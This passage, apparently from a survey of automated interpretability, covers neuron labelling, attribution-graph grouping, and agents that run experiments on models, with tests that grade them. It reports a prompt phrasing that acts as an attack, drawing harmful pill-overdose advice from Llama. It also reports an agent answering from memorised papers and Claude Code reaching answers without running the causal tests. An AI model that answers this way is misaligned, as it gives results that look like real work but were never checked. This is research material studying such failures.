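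Specific circuits transfer much less well, even between text and images within one model. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models five tasks, each in a text version and an image version. In one task, the model counts the bananas either in a list of words or in a picture. They ranked attention heads and MLP neurons with integrated gradients and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components.

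Two circuits with low overlap may still work the same way, since different components can do the same job. To test this, the researchers divided each circuit into the parts that process the data (the list or picture), the question and the final answer, and swapped each part between the two circuits. Swapping the question or answer parts hardly reduced faithfulness, although the question parts had only 12% of their components in common. Swapping the data parts reduced it greatly. A researcher who has explained how a model counts words can therefore expect the later steps to work similarly for pictures, but will have to find the components again and study the image processing from scratch.

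The comparison also suggested why these models do better on text. The activations of image tokens come to resemble those of the matching words only in late layers, when few layers remain to use them. Nikankin and colleagues copied the late activations of the image tokens back into earlier layers. Without any training, this closed about a third of the gap between scores on pictures and text on average. For example, if a model scored 90% on lists and 60% on pictures, its score on pictures would rise to 70%. Copying activations back also sends the image through some layers twice, so the improvement may come from the extra computation rather than the earlier resemblance to words.

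## Automatic labelling of neurons and circuits

A circuit search returns a list of neurons or features, and someone still has to work out what each one does. A person can read the activating examples for a few dozen neurons, but a large model has hundreds of thousands, so researchers now use language models to read the examples. The methods in this section automate the labelling, but people still decide in advance which evidence the labelling model is given, what it must write and how to score the result.

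### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, in three steps:

1. Show GPT-4 some texts that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation beside each token, and ask for a short explanation.
2. Give only the explanation to a simulator, which is another copy of GPT-4, and have it guess the neuron's activation on each token of further texts, on a scale from 0 to 10.
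3. Score the explanation by the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "Please pay by Friday noon" are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 0. Given the label "days of the week", the simulator guesses 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2. The score is 50/√(80 × 48) = 0.81, even though the label does not explain the neuron's response to "by".

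Few neurons scored this high. According to *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons*, 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons scored above 0.7, or 1.7%, the figure people later compared with Cammarata's audits. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, that most of these were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people.

### What a good score leaves out

Even the best scores were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences that fitted each explanation and searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the sentences that fitted its explanation (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the text on which the neuron fired (recall). One neuron labelled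 "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" but did respond to a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

This can happen because of how the scoring texts are chosen. OpenAI scored each explanation on ten texts, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the mistake shows up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. EleutherAI, a research group that also works on automatic labelling, describes the same weakness in several scoring methods, which reward labels for covering everything the neuron responds to but use random counterexamples that do little to penalise labels for covering too much.

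A more careful choice of texts would fix that problem, but the score would still reflect only what makes the neuron fire. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Its activation could cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could help the model count sentences. The label and score would be the same in either case.

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test what labelled neurons do. If a neuron represents years, then copying its activation from a prompt about one year into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to match the other year. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels implied. The neurons may still matter, because the model may well spread a year over many neurons, and swapping one would then change little. But the result means that a researcher who wants to edit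 a model's information about years can't pick the neuron by its label.

### Trained explainers

The next improvements made labels cheaper and raised their scores. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate labels for positive and negative activations. They kept OpenAI's three steps but replaced the general-purpose models with models trained for the task.

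The main gain came from writing many labels and keeping the best. For one neuron, five attempts included "specific terms related to technical information", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. Choi and colleagues generated 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, kept the highest-scoring ones, and trained an explainer to produce labels like them. The trained explainer did as well with 50 attempts as the untrained one did with 150. Choi and colleagues also trained a small simulator to score the labels, because prompting a large model to score every attempt would have been too slow. The whole project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

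On 100 random neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's labels scored 0.55. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. At that rate, labelling every neuron in the model would take more than 13 working years.

The comparison somewhat favours the machine, which had 25 attempts per neuron while the expert averaged three. The simulator had also been trained on automatic labels, so it may have become better at interpreting their style than a person's. With an untrained simulator, the gap narrowed to 0.38 against 0.34. By this measure, the automatic labels seem about as good as an expert's, and good enough to help search a model for neurons that might be relevant.

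The measure still has the old faults. Choi and colleagues scored labels mostly on the highest activations, and found that some neurons labelled as biblical were active on non-biblical text. They also say that their labels describe what neurons represent, not how the model uses those neurons.

### One neuron, several labels

Some low scores may come from asking for a single label when a neuron responds to several things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gave features more than one description, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) added a stage that revises each description against the neuron's activations. In NeuronScope, GPT-4o first writes broad explanations from the top-activating texts. The system splits these into single conditions, such as "fires on the symbol #", and groups conditions with similar wording. For each group, GPT-4o then rewrites the label up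 to five times, producing eight candidates each time and keeping the one with the highest simulation score.

Rewriting raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 across four layers in each of three models. In layer 9 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.62. Some gain is unsurprising because the system selects candidates by this same kind of score. The system found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

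These counts are not good evidence of how polysemantic the neurons are. Earlier software had labelled one Llama neuron as responding to American university towns, such as Corvallis and Rolla. NeuronScope gave it three labels: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. Each label includes the one before it, so they look more like three guesses at how broad one meaning is than three separate meanings. Cammarata would presumably count this neuron as having one main function.

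The cause is probably that NeuronScope groups sentences about the neuron instead of grouping its activations, so a wordier explanation can produce more meanings. DUNE, which splits a neuron by which inputs contributed to each activation, is a better way to count meanings. NeuronScope's labels are still more specific than a single vague label, so they are easier to prove wrong.

### From labels to circuits

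Explaining a circuit takes more than good labels for single neurons. An attribution graph can have hundreds of nodes, and a researcher has to group them into supernodes before anyone can follow it. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report that the grouping takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the whole sequence for circuits made of MLP neurons, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. ADAG first traces the circuit with RelP, the gradient method that treats nonlinear operations as constants. It then builds an attribution profile for each neuron, which records where the neuron's activation comes from and what it does to the output. For a neuron with activation a, an input token with vector xᵢ and a possible next token with logit yⱼ:

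input attribution = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution = a × ∂yⱼ/∂a

A neuron in the Dallas circuit might get most of its activation from the word "Dallas" and raise the logit for "Austin". Top-activating examples may not show this, because they highlight the word where the neuron fires, and the cause may be much earlier in the text. Arora and colleagues checked 128 neurons in each layer and found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain the activation only in the first three layers.

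The second stage groups neurons with similar profiles. Let u be the similarity of two neurons' input attributions and v the similarity of their output contributions, with negative values set to zero. ADAG combines them as

similarity = 2uv / (u + v)

which is high only if both are high. If u is 0.9 and v is 0.3, the result is 0.45, whereas a plain average would be 0.6. If the neurons read the same words but push the output in opposite directions, v is zero and so is the result. This matters because a group whose members cancel out would seem to do nothing when a researcher steers it. ADAG averages the similarities over all prompts in which both neurons appear, then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network and cuts the network where the links are weak.

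The formula worked as intended on questions about state capitals, where at most 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% for standard clustering methods. But the groups were not sharply separated. On a separation scale from −1 to 1, they scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. People also choose the number of groups, and the data don't clearly support one number over another.

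In the third stage, language models describe each group. Transluce's trained explainer writes a label for the inputs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 writes one for the effects on the output. The last stage scores both labels by simulation, as OpenAI did, and keeps the best of several attempts. Scoring the output labels is new. A simulator reads the label and predicts which next tokens the group will make more or less likely, so the label must describe the group's effect.

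Arora and colleagues compared these automatic labels with an expert's on eight groups assembled by hand for the Dallas question. The two sets of labels had nearly the same average scores for inputs (0.77 and 0.78), but the automatic labels scored higher for output effects, at 0.81 against the expert's 0.65.

### Do the labelled groups behave as described?

Intervening on the groups tests their labels more directly. Without intervention, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer. These effects fit the labels, although removing most other groups individually had little effect. The label "Dallas Texas" also suggests that ADAG put the city and the state in one group, which would make it harder to tell whether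 the model gets from one to the other in separate steps.

Arora and colleagues then tested ADAG on a case that nobody had worked out by hand. In the prompt, a user in a hurry complains of getting "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills, and Llama sometimes recommends taking them all at once. ADAG traced the circuits for about 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The researchers set the activations of some groups to zero or doubled them, generated 50 replies each time, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge how many gave harmful advice. Without any change, 28% did. The correlation in the table is between a group's attribution and the rate of harmful advice across the variants.

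| Label | Correlation | Harmful replies, group removed | Harmful replies, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The "safety redirect" group has only 13 neurons. Removing them tripled the rate of harmful advice, but also made 21% of replies incoherent. Doubling the activations of the neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" had a similar effect, which helps explain why the complaint containing that word works as an attack.

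Removing the other three groups did not have the effects their correlations suggested. If the label means what it seems to, removing "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful advice more common, but harmful advice stopped completely. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" made it twice as common. One possible reason for these results is that zeroing a group at every position also disrupts ordinary instruction-following, as Arora and colleagues suspect for the "urgent medication reminders" group. A researcher who had relied on the labels and correlations would have been wrong about more than half of these groups.

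### Testing features on related prompts

Birardi and Paulo group cross-layer transcoder features in the small model Gemma-2-2B by how they respond to a few probe prompts. For the Dallas question, a language model picks out the main concepts and writes probe prompts with a similar structure, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". Their program then records where each feature is most active.

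Fixed rules classed one feature as promoting the word "capital", because on the probes it peaked on whichever word came just before "capital", which was "is", "the" or "as". In the original question it peaked on "is", which alone might have suggested that it detects the verb. The rules can also class a feature as detecting one word, detecting a family of related words, or responding diffusely to a relationship. Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. Every decision comes from a written threshold, so a researcher can find out why a feature was placed in a particular supernode.

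To test the supernodes, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one state for another. For example, they suppressed the supernodes for Indiana, amplified those for Minnesota, and checked whether the model now named Saint Paul as the capital. The swap worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Swaps using random features, matched in number and layer, worked for 0.7% of pairs, and swaps using the most influential features in the graph worked for 4.2%. In a smaller test with Austin as the target, swaps using the automatic supernodes worked for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 for supernodes made by a person.

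These excellent controls could be applied to any method of grouping. The random features often suppressed the original answer even more than the labelled ones did, which confirms that breaking an answer is much easier than redirecting it. The 72.8% is a best case, because for each pair Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital supernodes and searched for a strength that worked. Some of the successful combinations also amplified features that promote the target capital directly, which could change the answer without any step through the state. Success was less consistent on other subjects, at 77.8% for book authors but 18.9% for painters' first names.

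### Asking a language model to do the grouping

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, took the simplest approach and asked a language model to group features by their descriptions. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five activating texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes supernodes, or groups of features. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, then merges groups that have the same meaning. This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

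They tested it on 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with an American state as the intermediate step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini produced a supernode for the right intermediate step in 97 of them. Of the other three, it missed the relevant features in two, and the pruned graph for the third contained none.

GPT-5 mini might have found a "Texas" group on thin evidence, because it was given the question while grouping and had already learned in training that Dallas is in Texas. Patel and colleagues' steering experiment reduces this concern, because suppressing the intermediate groups lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling them raised it. On arithmetic, where the steps are less obvious from the question, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier researchers had found.

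They also compared the automatic supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs. A language model was given a description of a supernode and ten features, one of which belonged to it. It picked the right feature 81% of the time for automatic supernodes of roughly the same size as the human-made ones, and 67% of the time for the human-made ones. The nine wrong options were features the method had left ungrouped, which are often irrelevant to the prompt. The test therefore shows that supernodes differ from ungrouped features, but not that they differ from each other.

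| | ADAG | Probe prompting | Direct grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | Effects of inputs on neurons and of neurons on outputs | Activations on related prompts | Written descriptions of features |
| What does the grouping | A clustering algorithm | Fixed rules | GPT-5 mini |
| What people must set | Number of groups | Roles and thresholds | Instructions for a useful group |
| Main weakness | Some labels fail when tested | Tried only on two-step factual questions | Ignores layers, positions and connections |

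Direct grouping is the sensible choice for a first look at many graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, had another model rate how interesting they were, then read the top ten themselves and found two worth reporting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model went on to write "of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning the name. A claim about how a circuit works also needs swaps with matched controls like Birardi and Paulo's.

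### Labels for neurons in the monkey brain

Neuroscientists have now applied the labelling method to the brain. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used it to describe 438 neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex, V1, and 205 in V4, an area further along the visual pathway. V1 neurons respond mostly to edges at particular angles, and a simple formula can describe their responses. No such formula exists for V4, where neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

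No animal could look at enough pictures for this, so Lad and colleagues used a digital twin, a neural network that predicts each cell's firing. They trained it on recordings from monkeys viewing photographs, then used it to predict every cell's response to 1.2 million images. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions for the 15 images with the highest predicted response and the 15 with the lowest, then summarised what each set had in common. For one V4 neuron, the summary was a prominent, high-contrast shape like an eye.

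An image generator then made new pictures from the summary, and a program shifted, rotated and resized them to suit the neuron. For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the best new picture produced a response above the 95th percentile of the neuron's responses to natural images. Random photographs adjusted in the same way did this for 8.8%. Generating a new stimulus from the label is a stricter test than OpenAI's correlation, because a label that leaves out an essential detail will tend to produce pictures that don't activate the neuron strongly.

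The twin predicted all these responses, and the monkeys never saw the new pictures, so the 96.1% measures how well the descriptions fit a model of the neurons, not the neurons themselves. Lad and colleagues kept only the cells that the twin predicted reasonably well, 52% of those recorded in V4. They also warn that the image generator, the captioning model and the V4 twin may share biases from similar training pictures. Random photographs mostly fail with the same twin, so shared biases can't explain the whole result, but only recordings from an animal can show how much of it holds for real neurons.

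The 95th percentile is also a fairly low threshold. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs lie above it, while the description came from the top 15. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the success rate in V4 was still 84.4%, and no random picture reached the threshold.

The V1 results are a useful check because what V1 neurons respond to is already known. Without being told anything about V1, the system described edges, their angles and their spacing. Its pictures excited V1 neurons as reliably as they excited V4 neurons, but its descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons worked for only 56.6% of them, against 23.5% for random pictures. Ordinary language may be too imprecise to specify the exact angles and spacings involved.

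Each stage runs once per neuron, so a picture that fails the test doesn't lead to a better description. Lad and colleagues propose giving the twin to an AI agent that could run thousands of cheap experiments on it, revise its hypotheses and pass only the most promising ones to researchers who work with animals.

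## Agents that choose their own experiments, and how they are graded

An interpretability agent is a language model with tools for experimenting on another model. It uses each result to choose what to do next, whereas the labelling systems described so far follow a fixed procedure.

### Who makes each decision

Every experiment on a model involves six decisions: which question to ask, which components to study, which inputs to use, how to intervene, when to stop, and what counts as proof. The table shows who usually makes them.

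| Decision | Hand analysis | Circuit search | Fixed labelling | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Components | Person | Algorithm | Person or earlier search | Usually a person |
| Inputs | Person | Person | Fixed rule | Agent |
| Intervention | Person | Fixed rule | Fixed rule, if any | Agent, with tools people wrote |
| Stopping point | Person | Person's threshold | Fixed number of steps | Agent, often up to a limit |
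| Standard of proof | Person | Person | Person | Person |

Wang and colleagues made all six decisions themselves for the Mary-and-John circuit, and ACDC automates only the choice of edges. ADAG automates more steps but runs them in the same order whatever it finds. An agent can change its plan in response to results, but its discoveries are still limited by the tools it has.

Even in ambitious proposals, people make the first and last decisions. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez imagines a doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis and asks how the system reached it. An agent would choose the interpretability methods, find the faulty association, compare ways to correct it and edit the model permanently. The doctor would supply the question and the correction, and an explanation would count as good only if it helped her spot the mistake.

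### A neuron that responds to neckties

Researchers at MIT built an early agent of this kind, MAIA, for vision models. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* follows it through the study of one neuron:

1. MAIA called a tool that fetches the photographs with the highest activations. They showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of chins and necks.
2. It proposed that the neuron detects facial expressions, chins or neckties.
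3. To test each idea separately, it generated new pictures and edited existing ones. In one test it added a bow tie to a picture of a face.
4. The neuron's activation rose, which favoured neckties.

The edit is informative because it changes one of three features that tend to appear together in the photographs and leaves the chin and the expression the same. The neuron could still be responding to any dark shape below a face, so a careful agent would try a scarf or a beard next.

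The MIT team graded MAIA on artificial neurons whose behaviour they knew, and on real neurons by how well its descriptions predicted activations on new images. Its descriptions beat those from earlier labelling methods and were often as good as those of human experts. However, MAIA sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis or drew a conclusion from very little evidence. To reduce the first problem, the team had a separate copy of the language model summarise the results, so that the copy testing the hypothesis did not also interpret the images.

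*Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which compared labelling methods, reran MAIA with GPT-4o and got no description on the first attempt for about 10 neurons in one network and 20 in another. Several open models couldn't operate MAIA at all, because they wrote code that didn't run or lost track of the images in a long prompt. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, SAIA, that can write code freely and reuse results from earlier experiments. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a MAIA-style agent labels visual concepts with much the same tools. Its instructions ask for small experiments of one to three prompts or edits, and a human-set rule makes it conclude after 25 rounds.

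### Functions with known answers

Grading an agent's description of a real neuron is hard because nobody knows the correct one. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, avoided this problem by writing more than 2,000 small functions themselves. Some do arithmetic and some rearrange strings. Others use a language model to imitate either a neuron that responds to one concept or a component that recalls facts, such as the capitals of countries, but fails for one region. The agent can call a function on any input but can't see its code.

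For one function, GPT-4 tried a few unrelated words and found that "car" scored 0.98 while "house" scored almost 0. It then tried aeroplanes, buses, boats, helicopters and motorcycles, and concluded that the function responds to ground vehicles, while the correct answer was road transport.

GPT-4 did worse on a numeric function that falls smoothly from 9.7 to 0.7. It sensibly called the function on every integer from −50 to 50, and the outputs clearly fell from 8.05 at 5 to 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. But GPT-4 misread them and reported that the fall was between −6 and 0.

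Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The evidence it started with made a large difference. In the concept test, another model read the agent's description and picked the matching input from three options, so guessing would score 33%. The table gives GPT-4's scores.

| | Experiments only | Ten prepared examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 56% | 89% | 89% |
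| Factual relations | 78% | 74% | 92% |

If a function responds to arachnids, an agent that starts with common words such as "apple" and "dog" may never find a word that triggers it. Including two relevant examples among the ten solves that problem, and the agent's own experiments then add nothing for concepts. They do help with relations, where the agent has to find the region where the rule fails. These scores come from 2023 models, but the distinction between finding a pattern and locating its exceptions applies to later agents too.

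### InterpAgent

A user has to tell MAIA which neuron to study. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system for language models that can also look for candidates to study. A supervising agent passes requests to two other agents, FeatureFinder and FeatureExplainer, which share a Python environment and a memory.

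Like a functional localizer, FeatureFinder compares groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, to find SAE features that are more active in one group than in the rest. It drops features with weak differences and has a language model screen the others, which leaves between 0.2% and 4% of the candidates. FeatureExplainer then writes a label for a feature, along with 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs the prompts through the model. It scores the label in seven ways and uses the weakest scores to improve it. It stops after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the best label stays the same, its average rank hardly improves, and new controls reveal no counterexamples.

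The label for one feature in a Gemma-2 model described "knowledge and understanding" expressions about technology and troubleshooting. FeatureExplainer found that the texts were in informal French, which the label left out. For another feature, labels about computer code and about medical research scored almost equally well, so the system reported the feature as polysemantic instead of choosing one label.

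The overall results are less convincing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared a one-shot label for each feature with labels from four rounds of refinement. One of the refined labels ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But with four refined labels and only one one-shot label, a refined label would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally good and their scores varied independently. By that standard, refinement showed no clear gain with Gemini or Claude, and the typical refined label from GPT-4o mini was worse than its one-shot label.

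The refined labels don't always score alike, and the fair figure would be nearer 50% if they did. Two refined labels for the French feature have nearly the same wording. On the prompts written for one of them, the feature was much more active than on the controls (Cohen's d = 2.53), but on the prompts written for the other, it was less active than on the controls (d = −0.72). The agent writes new prompts for each label, and the choice of prompts evidently affects the score a great deal. Another of the seven scores can reward vague labels. One or two random words in an activating text are highlighted, and the label gets credit when a language model accepts them as the cause, though a precise label should often rule them out.

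Comparing the results with earlier human work is more informative. The OpenAI team that trained weight-sparse transformers had identified four neurons in one layer that help a model close a quotation mark correctly. FeatureFinder searched the same layer with 16 groups of Python prompts and found two of the four. One of the neurons it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, so that neuron's activity could not distinguish the groups of prompts. A person had chosen those groups, which partly determined what the system could find.

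### Six published circuits

Published circuits seem to be a natural test for interpretability agents, because experts have already described what each component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a test and then checked whether it was a good one. They used six published circuit analyses: the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, comparing years, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components.

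Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received one component at a time, along with 20 prompts. It had tools to list the tokens in a prompt with their positions, show where a head attends, perform activation patching, and run the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate activation to see which words score highest. In each round the agent analysed the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and specified new experiments. It stopped when it judged a hypothesis proved. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions.

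In one example of this loop, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of Wang and colleagues' name movers. In the first results, the head put more than 80% of its attention on the person who was not giving the object, and its output strongly favoured that person's name. The agent considered five explanations, including a rule about giving, a general rule about "the other person" and a preference for whichever name came first. To tell them apart, it wrote sentences in which people talked or listened instead of giving, reversed the order of the names, added a third person and patched the head's output. It concluded that the head finds a human recipient by attending to whoever is not acting.

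This describes the head's behaviour well but credits the head with something other heads do. According to Wang and colleagues, inhibition heads in earlier layers steer the name mover away from the repeated name. An agent that examines one head at a time, without a tool for path patching, is unlikely to discover this.

Across all six tasks, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component analysis. Haklay and colleagues compared it with a one-shot baseline, in which Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its description in a single pass. GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each description to one of the published ones. Both systems came fairly close to the experts but did not consistently match them, and the agent did no better overall than the baseline.

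Haklay and colleagues found reasons to doubt that the exam could have detected an improvement from letting the agent choose its own experiments. Choosing experiments may still have been useless, since the agent started with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts, which may already have contained most of the answer.

### Why matching a paper is weak evidence

The published labels are sometimes disputable. An earlier paper called one Pythia head a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the head's strongest attention in only 42% of cases. Whether the old label is wrong depends on how often a head must attend most to the previous token to count as a previous-token head. They also found several heads in the box-tracking circuit that didn't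 behave as the original paper described, so an agent that reported their behavior accurately would lose marks.

Claude had also memorised published answers. When the researchers asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the types of head and most of their exact locations. This was not apparent from its normal output, which never mentioned recognising the task, rarely used the paper's terms, and still contained mistakes in its descriptions. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit.

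To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, the team corrupted the tool results:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Performance barely changed until α passed 0.7, then fell sharply for both systems. Memory alone therefore can't explain their success, because the noise wouldn't have affected a system that used only memory. But a system that relied partly on memory would produce the same curve as one that read the noisy outputs carefully. Suppose the logit lens gives the right name a probability of 0.9 on every prompt, and shuffling moves that 0.9 to a random word. At α = 0.6, the right name still gets about 0.36 and the random word about 0.54. A careful reader could recover the pattern, because the right name keeps appearing while the random word changes from prompt to prompt.

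Even an unfamiliar circuit may be easy to guess. Claude said it did not know the box-tracking paper, but from one example it often produced an account broadly like the published one. The year-comparison task is even easier, because the paper puts all the attention heads in one group and all the MLP layers in another, so anyone who knows a component's type also knows its group.

Finally, grading only the answer gives no credit for how the agent reached it. The agent tested its ideas on new kinds of sentence, including some about companies instead of people. The one-shot system couldn't run such tests, but it earned the same mark for a correct description.

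### Exchanging heads that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They exchange the query and key weights separately from the value and output weights. The distance between heads 1 and 2 is

d(1, 2) = ½ [√J(queries and keys) + √J(values and outputs)]

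where J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the model's predictions before and after each exchange.

For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head fits better in another group. The table gives average scores for five tasks.

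| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups did best or tied for best, and both automatic systems beat random groups. In every task except the Pythia one, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published groups. Results varied a lot between runs of the same agent, so the test is useful for choosing among them.

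Exchanging weights between heads that an agent has grouped together can't replace a test of the agent's descriptions, because the agent could group the heads correctly and describe all of them wrongly. Two heads in different layers might also do the same job but read their information from different directions in the residual stream, so exchanging their weights would disrupt the model despite their shared function.

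### Circuits built to have an answer

Another way to prevent memorisation is to build new circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components. A compiler produced each transformer from a short program, and further training made the weights look more natural while keeping each component's role. One program outputs the running fraction of tokens that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks.

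The agent, HyVE, observes a component, states a hypothesis and writes code to test it. For the fraction circuit, it proposed that the MLP detects "x", then swapped the MLP's activations between "x" and other tokens to see whether the output changed as if the tokens themselves had been swapped. If a test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE has up to two more attempts. The table shows results for four underlying models. It also shows how many components each model described correctly in a real circuit of ten components, which Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers.

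| Model | Correct role category | Correct account of the task | Code that ran | Correct in Llama, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | – |

The role categories are a lenient measure because there are only five, and an agent that always chose the most common one would be right 44% of the time. Success on the small artificial circuits also did not predict success on the real Llama circuit. Gemini gave the best accounts of the artificial tasks but got seven of the ten Llama components wrong, often because it treated a component as causal when the logit lens only showed the right answer there. Several components in the Llama circuit look important but have little effect when ablated, and an agent needs to intervene to identify them.

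The models had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them. On a sample of 17 components, human raters found that the three stronger models almost always based their first hypothesis on what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but about half its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests more often left part of the hypothesis unexamined.

The comparison with Claude Code, a general programming agent, shows why the process needs grading. On 31 of the circuits, Claude Code received the same information as HyVE but no prescribed sequence of steps. It got the overall task right 76.7% of the time, the same as HyVE with the same Claude model, but ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network, so those four answers, even if correct, are not findings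 about the network's mechanism.

### Better evidence or more experiments

Agents can also investigate a whole model. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on some narrow subject, and an auditor wants to know which. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave an agent a head start by comparing the model's activations with those of the original. They ran both models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

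δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before)

The method, called the Activation Difference Lens, translates δ into words and also uses it to steer the fine-tuned model. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its δ translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered with δ, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about cat coffee.

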